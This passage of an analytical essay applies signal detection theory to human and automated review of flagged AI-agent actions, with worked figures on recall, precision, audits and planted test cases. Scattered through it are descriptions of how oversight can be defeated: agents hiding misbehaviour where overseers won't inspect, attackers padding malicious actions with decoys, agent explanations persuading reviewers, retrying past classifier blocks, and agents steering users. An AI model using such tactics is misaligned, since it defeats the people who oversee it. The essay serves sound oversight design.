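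Detecting a decline takes even more cases. Suppose her hit rate is 84% in the morning and 69% in the afternoon. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the manager would need about 125 bad commands from each half of the day. Finding that many would take nearly 800 hours of reading in the lenient queue. In the strict queue it would take only about 26 hours, although the agent would have to produce more than 500,000 outputs to supply the cases.

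Reviewers at AI companies may see even fewer cases. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. At that rate, reviewers would take nearly four years to see 96 bad transcripts if 1% of those they read were bad, and six weeks if 32% were.

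The same figures show that a large number of flags doesn't guarantee high recall. Only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so what reviewers catch depends almost entirely on how well the automated filter selects flags. If the filter drops a bad transcript that the monitor flagged, reviewers won't see it, just as if the monitor had missed it.

Managers can look for indirect signs instead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether reviewers spend less time on each item while approving as many as before. This check requires no known bad cases, but practice also makes people faster. They warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

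### When nobody learns the truth

Measuring a hit rate also requires knowing which commands were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the correct outcome will be difficult or impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. This makes it hard to prove that an overseer relied too heavily on a machine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) raise the same problem for regulators in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, because definitions of fairness conflict and no system can satisfy them all.

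A company with no independent way to check flags may treat the reviewer's decision as the truth. Every flagged output she rejects then counts as a true positive, and every one she accepts counts as a false positive. Her measured hit rate is 100% whatever she does, and the tool's apparent precision depends on her criterion. The table applies this to the ideal reviewer from earlier, who has a d′ of 2.

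| | Flags rejected | Apparent precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient setting, equal costs | 15 of 8,860 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Lenient setting, miss costs 100 times as much | about 1,560 of 8,860 | 18% | 1% |
| Strict setting, equal costs | 42 of 146 | 29% | 32% |
| Strict setting, miss costs 100 times as much | 128 of 146 | 88% | 32% |

Checking one engineer's verdicts against another's can make her look much less accurate than she is. Suppose two engineers each catch 84% of bad commands and wrongly reject 16% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the manager treats the second engineer's verdicts as the truth, the first engineer will appear to have a hit rate of about 20% and a d′ of about 0.1 in the lenient queue, instead of 84% and 2, because most of the commands the second engineer rejects are good. In the strict queue, she will appear to have a hit rate of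 64% and a d′ of about 1.2, which are still too low but much less misleading.

People may also disagree about what should count as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studied 125 actions by AI agents and found a kappa of 0.52 between raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters sorted the actions into two equally common groups, that kappa would mean they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

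The engineer can also mislead herself about the tool's precision. She hears about the good commands she blocks, but if she assumes that every command she accepted was a false alarm, she counts the bad ones she missed as false alarms too. The tool then seems less precise, so she raises her criterion and misses more bad commands.

Suppose she treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a wrong rejection and repeatedly updates her estimate of the tool's precision in this way. In the lenient queue, the number of bad commands she catches falls from 43 of 95 to about 12. In the strict queue, she keeps catching about 45 of 46. If she treats a miss as 100 times as bad, the number she catches in the lenient queue falls only from 81 to 79. So a fully alert reviewer can develop a severe cry-wolf effect, but only if she gives too little weight to misses.

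### Many kinds of bad output on one scale

The basic theory uses a single curve for all bad outputs. Some kinds may be much harder for a flagging tool to detect than others, and its overall recall can hide the difference.

Suppose five of the company's 100 bad commands are attempts to disable its backups, and the tool has a d′ of 2 for these, compared with 3 for the rest. At the lenient setting, the tool flags about 94% of all bad commands but only 74% of these attempts. At the strict setting, it flags 14% of them. Lowering the threshold therefore roughly doubles recall for ordinary bad commands and multiplies it by about five for attempts to disable the backups.

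The strict setting then loses the advantage it had in the earlier estimate for unusual commands. With the detection rates from the smartphone game, it catches at most 13% of the attempts on the backups (14% × 92%), while the lenient setting catches about 20% (74% × 27%). If the kinds of attempt that are hardest to recognise are also the most harmful, this is a strong argument for high recall.

Some problems appear only when many outputs are compared, and no threshold for flagging individual outputs can replace that comparison. For example, a hiring tool's rejection of one applicant may look reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds of decisions would reveal that the tool rejects women more often. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting single outputs from longer-term oversight, which can monitor fairness between groups across many decisions.

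### When a check takes an hour

Participants in the simulated chemical plant could check an alarm in 8 or 14 seconds, and the check always gave them the right answer. But an AI agent's record of its work can run to tens of thousands of words, and a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need nearly an hour and a half to read 20,000. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are scattered across components that can change or disappear, and that finding out why an agent chose a particular tool can be impossible in practice.

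If each of the engineer's checks took an hour instead of two minutes, the lenient queue would take 8,860 hours, more than four years of full-time work, and the strict queue would take 146 hours. When misses do serious harm, the lenient setting catches about 35 more bad commands than the strict one, so each extra catch would take roughly 250 hours.

If the engineer catches 85% of the bad commands she reads in the lenient queue, she prevents one miss for every 110 flags. Reading those flags is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than losing 110 hours of her work, even before counting the good commands she wrongly blocks. In the strict queue, she prevents a miss about every three hours.

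Long records are also hard for the flagging tool. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could recognise runs in which an agent made a decision it should have disclosed to the user. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of those runs but also 88% of the runs with nothing to disclose. GLM-5.3 did much better on a different set, using the paper's method for grounding judgments in evidence. It flagged 76% of the runs that warranted disclosure and 12% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.9.

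If the d′ of the software company's tool fell from 3 to 1.9, the tool would have to flag about 40% of good outputs to reach 95% recall. Nobody could read that many long records, so the company would have to accept lower recall or let software do most of the checking. Long checks therefore favour high precision more clearly than anything in the alarm experiments does, unless a miss would be catastrophic.

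### Flags that come with an explanation

Reviewers can save time by reading an explanation of the flag or a summary of what the agent did. Unlike a siren, which can only attract attention, such text can also persuade. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, and that people rarely examine them in detail and may fixate on the first one they read. They also cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

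The agent's own account of its work is a particular risk. Suppose it makes every command look one standard deviation less suspicious to the engineer, and she doesn't allow for this. Her sensitivity stays the same, but she needs more evidence to reject anything. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the number of bad commands she catches in the lenient queue falls from 81 to 49. In the strict queue it falls only from 46 to 45, because she was already willing to reject almost everything there.

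An explanation from the flagging tool could do the opposite. If it made every flagged command look one standard deviation more suspicious, she would catch 93 bad commands in the lenient queue instead of 81, but she would also block about 4,500 good ones instead of 1,480. To help without blocking more good commands, explanations must be more convincing for true flags than for false ones. They could greatly reduce the review time that high recall requires if they let her recognise a harmless command in a few seconds.

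There is some evidence that AI advice can steer people. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. How much of this was persuasion depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the way an AI system presents its help can shift people's criterion while their accuracy looks the same, so a company that checked only accuracy would not notice. Expertise in the subject didn't prevent the shift.

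### Cases that both find hard

The earlier calculations showed that a reviewer adds less when she and the tool respond to the same evidence. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition, where the software sometimes reports that photographs of two different people show the same person. They showed such false matches from four commercial algorithms to 801 people with no special training. Each person judged nine pairs of photographs of different people and three pairs of the same person, without seeing the algorithm's verdict.

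Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would pass only a fairly lenient threshold, at which the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Their d′ for these was 1.81. They accepted 21% of the false matches that would pass a much stricter threshold, with an error rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and their d′ fell to 1.24. The researchers had chosen the most similar pairs in each range, so typical false matches would probably be easier to reject.

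Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings could therefore increase the risk in uses such as law enforcement. But a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 produces a hundredth as many false matches as a threshold of one in 1,000. The stricter setting makes the reviewer less useful, but even if reviewers accept two and a half times as large a share of the false matches, only about one-fortieth as many get through.

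The algorithms were about equally accurate on their own, but reviewers found some algorithms' mistakes easier to catch than others'. For the most convincing false matches, reviewers' d′ was 1.44 with one algorithm and 1.06 with another. So a company choosing between two flagging tools with the same recall and precision should also test how well its reviewers can recognise each tool's false alarms.

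Shared evidence also makes the tool's misses harder to find. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the bad commands that the tool misses tend to look harmless to the engineer too. The gap between her average impressions of good and bad commands shrinks from 2 standard deviations to about 1.6 among unflagged outputs at the strict setting, and to 1.1 at the lenient one. Spot checks of unflagged outputs would therefore find fewer problems than her usual hit rate suggests. They are still more worthwhile under the strict setting, because it leaves many more bad commands to find and these are easier to recognise.

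### Paying for attention

So far, the engineer has read carefully because she wants to prevent harm. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by two of the school's researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, on companies that have to pay people for this effort. As AI errors become rarer, the pay required to keep people checking rises sharply. A company may then prefer to rely on the AI alone, or even to use a less reliable AI that keeps people more engaged.

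Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The reason is easiest to see if the company pays a fixed amount, R, for each correct decision. A reviewer who accepts everything is right about every good item, so effort increases her pay only when an item is bad. If a share p of items is bad and she catches a share e of those, effort adds R × p × e to her average pay per item. Suppose this effort costs her the equivalent of e² ÷ 2 in pay. Her best choice is then e = R × p, so to get her to catch a share e of the bad items, the company must set R at e ÷ p.

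In the engineer's queue, p is the tool's precision. To give her enough incentive to catch half of the bad commands, the company would have to pay about 1.6 units per correct decision in the strict queue and 47 in the lenient one. The lenient queue also has 60 times as many flags, so the total bill would be about 2,000 times as high. More elaborate payment schemes might cost less, but Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the required amount still rises without limit as errors become rarer. They propose rewarding people for catching planted cases instead.

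This is an argument for high precision, which is a better solution than using a worse AI agent because a stricter flagging threshold makes bad commands more common in the queue without making them more common in the company's systems. But the model assumes that reviewers work only as hard as their pay justifies and that the company can tell which decisions were correct. Many engineers would read carefully without a bonus because they don't want to lose a customer's data. The model's prediction is more worrying when the reviewers are contractors who check thousands of items for a company they hardly know.

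### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer's sensitivity can also decline over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because people get less practice at work they leave to a system. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

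They also describe how poor oversight could make AI systems worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve anything that sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage close reading.

Suppose the engineer's d′ falls from 2 to 1 and she adjusts her criterion optimally. If misses do serious harm, she catches 68 bad commands in the lenient queue instead of 81, and wrongly blocks about 2,950 good ones instead of 1,480. In the strict queue she still catches 46, because she can reject nearly everything. A high-recall tool therefore depends more on keeping reviewers skilled than a high-precision one does. Neither queue gives her practice at writing commands herself, though the lenient one shows her a wider range of what agents do.

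Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their evidence for skill loss comes largely from people who use AI for their own work, including studies of essay writing and users' self-reports. This evidence makes a decline in professional reviewers' skills plausible, but doesn't show how large the decline would be or whether the flagging threshold affects it.

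### Does the theory survive with better inputs?

A defender of signal detection theory could reply that none of this refutes it. The formula for the best criterion must contain the right precision and costs, but people need not learn an alarm's precision from feedback. Within the theory, reading time is another cost, each kind of bad output can have its own curve, a persuasive explanation shifts the evidence, and shared mistakes are a correlation. The calculations in this section handle them all this way.

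This reply is largely right, and it explains why no single threshold suits every reviewer. But the company must still estimate precision, sensitivity and correlations, which requires cases whose true answers are known. Such cases are scarce when problems are rare and reviewers disagree. The theory can show how much a wrong estimate would matter, but it can't supply a better one. It also can't determine which of two standards of fairness to use, and a reviewer who applies one perfectly could appear to have no sensitivity when judged by the other.

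The curves may also move when the threshold does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its bad behaviour there. An attacker could also exploit a lenient tool by surrounding a malicious action with many harmless but suspicious-looking ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this attack on a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the queue grows. The software company would have to re-estimate its curves whenever agents or attackers changed their behaviour, and for this it would most need the bad commands that nobody had noticed.

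## Can a review system keep high recall without wearing out its reviewers?

The software company can have software check the flags again before the engineer sees them, grade them by how likely they are to be true, tell her how often flags are right, or mix known bad commands into her queue. All four methods are meant to keep the high recall of a lenient threshold without wearing out the reviewer. Checking the flags again is best supported by the numbers, although they come from a small set of real cases.

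### A second look by software

Anthropic's auto mode classifier, as the company described it in March 2026, works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Any action it allows will run. If it blocks an action, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action runs.

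The fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The effect on precision depends on the base rate:

| Share of actions that are bad | Precision of the fast filter alone | Precision of both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
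| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The software company's base rate is one bad command in 1,000. If it ran this classifier on 100,000 outputs, the fast filter alone would send the engineer about 8,585 flags, which would take her 286 hours to read. Using both stages would reduce that to about 483 flags and 16 hours, but would miss about ten of the 93 bad commands that the fast filter had flagged.

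The fast filter's hit and false-alarm rates give it a d′ of about 2.9. If its developers had tightened its threshold until it stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions, instead of adding the reasoning stage, its recall would have dropped to about 59%, compared with 83% for the two stages together. The reasoning stage is better at telling good actions from bad, and it is practical because it runs on fewer than one action in ten.

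If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would catch about 80 bad commands in the fast filter's queue and wrongly block about 1,450 good ones. In the two-stage queue, she would catch nearly all 83 bad commands and wrongly block about 280 good ones. So the extra 270 hours spent reading the fast filter's queue would gain her nothing. This again assumes independent mistakes, but the false alarms that remain after careful reasoning are probably the ones most likely to fool her too.

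These miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the rise from 6.6% to 17% depends on a handful of them. If the true miss rate were 30%, the engineer would catch about 70 bad commands. But adding the reasoning stage also raised misses in a larger test, from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a colleague who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. That colleague could clear this up in seconds if asked. The software company could therefore have the reasoning stage assess separately whether a command is dangerous and whether anyone authorised it, and send every dangerous command with only implied permission to a person for review.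 Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands this would add. It tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Rules and retries

Auto mode also uses fixed rules to keep most actions away from the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because developers can inspect and undo them later. These rules sort actions by the harm they could do rather than by how suspicious they look, so they don't need a threshold. But a rule may be too broad. Many users had written rules that let the agent run any script. Auto mode suspends these rules, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that can do the most damage.

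When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so an occasional false alarm causes little disruption. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

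But retries also give a badly behaved agent more chances. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying would succeed within three attempts 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the classifier will tend to classify similar attempts the same way, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to try to get around a block. Still, a company that adopts this design should let a person see what the agent did after each block, at least for the most dangerous kinds of command.

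### Layers and random audits

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for monitoring activity inside the company. It starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and the chain ends with a human response.

A chain like this can greatly shrink the review queue. Suppose each of four automated layers passed on 95% of the bad cases it received and 10% of the good ones. Out of the software company's 100,000 outputs, reviewers would see 81 of the 100 bad ones and only about ten false alarms. Real layers won't do as well, because a harmless action flagged by one layer will often be flagged by the next. Each layer can only lower recall, because it can't recover a case that an earlier layer dropped.

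The final reviewers can't tell how much recall they have lost, because all the misses are in the activity that the system cleared. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but these cover only incidents that someone noticed and attacks that the testers thought of. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic. An audit can estimate recall if it includes a random sample of cleared activity, because the auditor knows what share she has read and can use it to estimate the total number of misses. Searching only the cleared items that the tool rated most suspicious isn't enough, because the tool is most likely to have missed problems in the items it rated least suspicious.

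Random audits take a lot of reading when misses are rare. With Anthropic's two-stage rates, the software company's cleared pile would hold 17 bad commands among about 99,500, or one in 5,850. Reading a random 5% of the pile would take 166 hours, ten times as long as reading the flags, and there would be a 42% chance of finding no bad commands. If the reviewers found none, the company still couldn't rule out having missed 58, which would put recall at 59%.

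The company can make better use of the same hours by sampling some parts of the pile more heavily than others. The fast filter flagged about 8,100 of the cleared commands before the reasoning stage cleared them, and roughly one in 780 of these is bad. Among the commands that the fast filter let through, about one in 13,850 is bad. An auditor would find a missed command every 26 hours in the smaller group and every 460 hours in the larger one. She could therefore read 10% of the smaller group and 1% of the larger one, then multiply the misses she finds by 10 and 100 respectively to estimate the totals. She can't skip the larger group, because it would contain any attack that looks entirely innocent.

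Auditors also face the low-prevalence effect at its strongest. If they recognise only half of the bad commands they read, the company will estimate that it has missed half as many as it has. Mixing the audit sample into the engineer's ordinary queue would stop her from knowing which commands the system had cleared, but a 5% sample would far outnumber the flagged ones and cut the share of bad commands in her queue from 17% to 1.5%. Short, separate audit sessions are probably better, with known bad commands added to check whether the auditors are paying attention.

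### A model reviewer has its own criterion

A model that checks flags can be too strict or too lenient, just as a person can, and the text it is given can shift its criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,551 judgments by five language models. Each model accepted or rejected an assistant's restaurant recommendation, given the user's requirements and excerpts from real reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in each of those cases one of the excerpts revealed the problem.

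The researchers varied how the assistant explained its work. Some recommendations came with no explanation, some with a short list of steps, some with a detailed walk through every requirement, and some with a detailed walk-through that also claimed to have re-examined one requirement. When a recommendation was bad, it broke the requirement that the assistant claimed to have re-examined, so the claim was false. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described.

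An impressive account didn't fool the models. They rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the assistant claimed. But three of them also rejected many more of the good ones:

| Good recommendations wrongly rejected | Unlabelled, no account | Unlabelled, fullest account | Labelled, no account | Labelled, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
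| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models, both versions of Claude Opus, changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels. Across all five models without labels, d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The models could still distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, but needed less evidence to reject a recommendation.

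Missing labels explain part of this. When excerpts had no labels, the model's stated reason for about 60% of its wrong rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant the excerpt described. That reason no longer appeared once labels were added. The software company could do the same by marking every line of a log with the command and server it belongs to, which takes almost no effort.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to the assistant's claims of having checked its work, not just to length, because the longest account did no more harm than the second longest. This is suggestive, but the accounts became more assertive as they became longer, and Qwen was already rejecting 98% of good recommendations with the second longest, which left little room for the longest to do more harm.

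A reviewer this strict would be of little use as a second stage. Suppose Qwen checked the engineer's lenient queue and wrongly rejected commands at the same rates as in the experiment without labels. It would leave her about 5,080 of the 8,760 false alarms to read if the agent gave no account, and about 8,410 if it gave the fullest account. Anthropic's reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms that reached it. The company also couldn't use Qwen's confidence to send her only the doubtful cases, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

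Misses were already so rare that greater strictness gained very little. According to Chen and colleagues, when good and bad recommendations were equally common, the detailed account was worthwhile only if a miss was about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the lenient queue, where good commands outnumber bad ones 92 to 1, a miss would have to be about 1,400 times as bad.

These results add a reason to withhold the agent's own account from a model that reviews it. Auto mode's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because Anthropic worried that an agent could persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on the test of overstepping. Showing it only the agent's actions gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked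 for. Changing what a model reviewer reads can therefore trade misses against false alarms, much as moving a threshold does.

However, the restaurant experiment doesn't settle Anthropic's original worry, because the evidence of a problem was always visible, and an agent hiding something would leave that evidence out. Nobody ran the same test on people either, so we shouldn't assume that a long account would make the engineer stricter too.

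### Flags that state a likelihood

A flagging tool usually scores each output, but an ordinary flag shows only that the score was above the threshold. A graded flag shows more about the score. The software company could keep its lenient threshold and mark a flag red if the score also passes the strict threshold, and amber if it doesn't.

| | All flags alike | Red flags | Amber flags |
|---|---|---|---|
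| Flags | about 8,860 | about 146 | about 8,710 |
| Share that are true | 1 in 93 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 179 |
| Bad commands an ideal reviewer catches | 81 of 95 | 46 of 46 | 37 of 49 |
| Good commands she wrongly blocks | about 1,480 | 82 | about 855 |

If a miss is still 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, an ideal reviewer who saw the colours would catch 83 bad commands instead of 81 and wrongly block about 940 good ones instead of 1,480. She would need less evidence to reject a red-flagged command than an amber-flagged one. She could also read the red flags first, which would take five hours and cover nearly half of the bad commands.

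The amber queue would still take 290 hours, with one bad command every six hours. If the engineer is busy, she may come to treat amber as safe and stop reading those flags. The company would then be using the strict setting in practice, while its records still showed 95% recall.

Real people don't always gain from the extra information. Wickens and Colcombe's three-level cockpit alert gave pilots no general benefit, and Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that graded flags can do harm. Students searched simulated subway X-rays for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the images. The ordinary alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the system was less confident. Depending on the group, the system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the students knew the rate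 for their group.

When the system was right 90% of the time, students did significantly worse with graded flags. Their average d′ was 1.87, compared with about 2.8 with the ordinary alarm and 2.56 for the system on its own. At 70% and 80% reliability, their performance didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of flag. In interviews, students in the 70% group said they preferred graded flags because they wanted more information from a system they didn't trust, but that preference doesn't show that they found more weapons.

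The drop at 90% is strange, because the graded flags contained all the information the ordinary ones did. Only about 16 images in 100 got an uncertain message. A student who followed every confident message and tossed a coin for the rest would have had a d′ of about 2.4. So doubt about the uncertain images can't explain the result by itself. The students would also have had to overrule some of the confident messages. With only six students in each group, the result may also be partly chance, and the experiment is too small to show how the company should mark its flags.

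Zhou also tried an arrangement like the software company's, in which the system hid every image it judged safe and students checked only the ones marked "Danger". Students in the 90% group gave this arrangement the highest trust ratings, although most of the differences weren't statistically significant. By design, the hidden images contained one in ten of the forbidden items, so people may be most comfortable with a filter when they can't see what it misses.

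### Telling reviewers what a flag is worth

The engineer would need about ten hours of false alarms to conclude that fewer than 1% of her flags are true. The company could save her that time by telling her the tool's precision.

This would make her catch more only if she had believed that true flags were rarer than they are. If a long run of false alarms has convinced her that only one flag in 1,000 is true, she will catch only 42 of the 95 bad commands in the lenient queue, even if she gives misses their full weight of 100. Learning that the figure is one in 93 would raise this to 81. But if she had started out believing that one flag in ten was true, she would have caught 94 and wrongly blocked about 5,090 good commands. Learning the true figure would then lower her catches to 81 and the number of wrongly blocked commands to 1,480. Both changes are improvements under the company's weighting,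 but a manager who looked only at catches would think the second was a mistake.

The experimental evidence for disclosure is modest. Schuler found that people who knew in advance how likely an alarm was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who didn't. Both groups got feedback after each trial, so the second group could soon work out the likelihood themselves. The engineer gets much less feedback, so the information should help her more. However, Knocton's sonar novices hardly changed their criterion when they knew the tool's setting.

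Disclosing the error rates also doesn't give reviewers more time. Manzey and colleagues told all their participants the alarm system's true error rates, but people with three tasks still ignored most alarms at 10% precision. If the company told an overworked engineer that 92 flags in 93 were false, she could reasonably take it as permission to skip them. It would help to tell her in the same message that the queue holds 95 of every 100 bad commands, and what harm a missed one would do.

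The announced precision also has to be accurate. A company that counts every flagged output its reviewers approve as a false alarm will understate precision whenever they miss a real problem, and announcing that figure will make them miss more. Precision also varies between kinds of flag. If one flag in 500 is true for directory deletions and one in five for changes to the backups, the overall average would make the engineer too suspicious of flagged deletions and too relaxed about flagged backup changes. Separate figures would be more useful, but each needs its own set of cases with known answers.

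### Planted cases

Airports have for years used threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was fake. This gives screeners practice and prompt feedback, and it shows managers how many of the fake threats each person catches.

Inserting simulated explosives may do less to counter the low-prevalence effect, because they still appear in only about 1–2% of images. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways of getting people to adopt a better criterion when targets were that rare, and most failed. They succeeded by interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got full feedback. People then kept a better criterion when targets became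 rare again and the feedback stopped.

This fits the later finding by Lyu and colleagues that people carry a criterion from a period with feedback into one without it. The engineer's training examples should therefore include many bad commands, even though her real queue contains few.

The company could plant bad commands throughout the lenient queue or use bursts. To make one flag in ten bad, it would have to plant about 880 commands, which would add 29 hours of reading. Bursts of ten minutes for every hour in the queue would add about 49 hours but leave the queue unchanged. The 2007 experiments involved quick image searches rather than careful reading, so we don't know whether the effect of a burst would last an hour.

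Planting makes the engineer behave as though bad commands were more common than they are, which helps only if her criterion is too strict. An engineer who treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, when the company thinks it is 100 times as bad, catches 43 bad commands in the lenient queue. If planted cases led her to act as though one flag in ten were true, she would catch 81 and wrongly reject about 1,500 good commands, which is almost exactly what the company wants. But an engineer who already gave misses their full weight would become too lenient about flagging and wrongly reject about 5,090 good commands. The benefit may also be smaller in practice. Going by the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found at 1% and 10% prevalence, planting would help the first engineer catch about 13 more real bad commands.

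Planted cases are more certain to help with measurement. With 880 of them, a manager could estimate the engineer's hit rate to within two or three percentage points, compared with about ten points using only the 95 real bad commands. The company could also reward her for catching planted cases, as Yin and colleagues propose. To test the tool as well as the engineer, the company would have to insert some of them before the tool screens the commands.

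A planted command must never run, even if the engineer approves it, and catching one shouldn't set off a real investigation. She should know that the company plants cases, but if she learns to recognise them, she may catch them all and miss the real ones. She might also dismiss a real attack as another test.

Finding enough realistic cases is harder. Anthropic had 52 real examples of overstepping, so a company that wanted 880 would have to invent most of them. Invented cases may be too easy to catch. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send data out but 17% of the real oversteps, although the two sets also contained different kinds of action. If planted cases are easier for the engineer by the same margin, a measured hit rate of 94% could mean a true rate of 83%. Disguised versions of past incidents would be more realistic, but they would leave out any kind of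 bad command that nobody has caught before.
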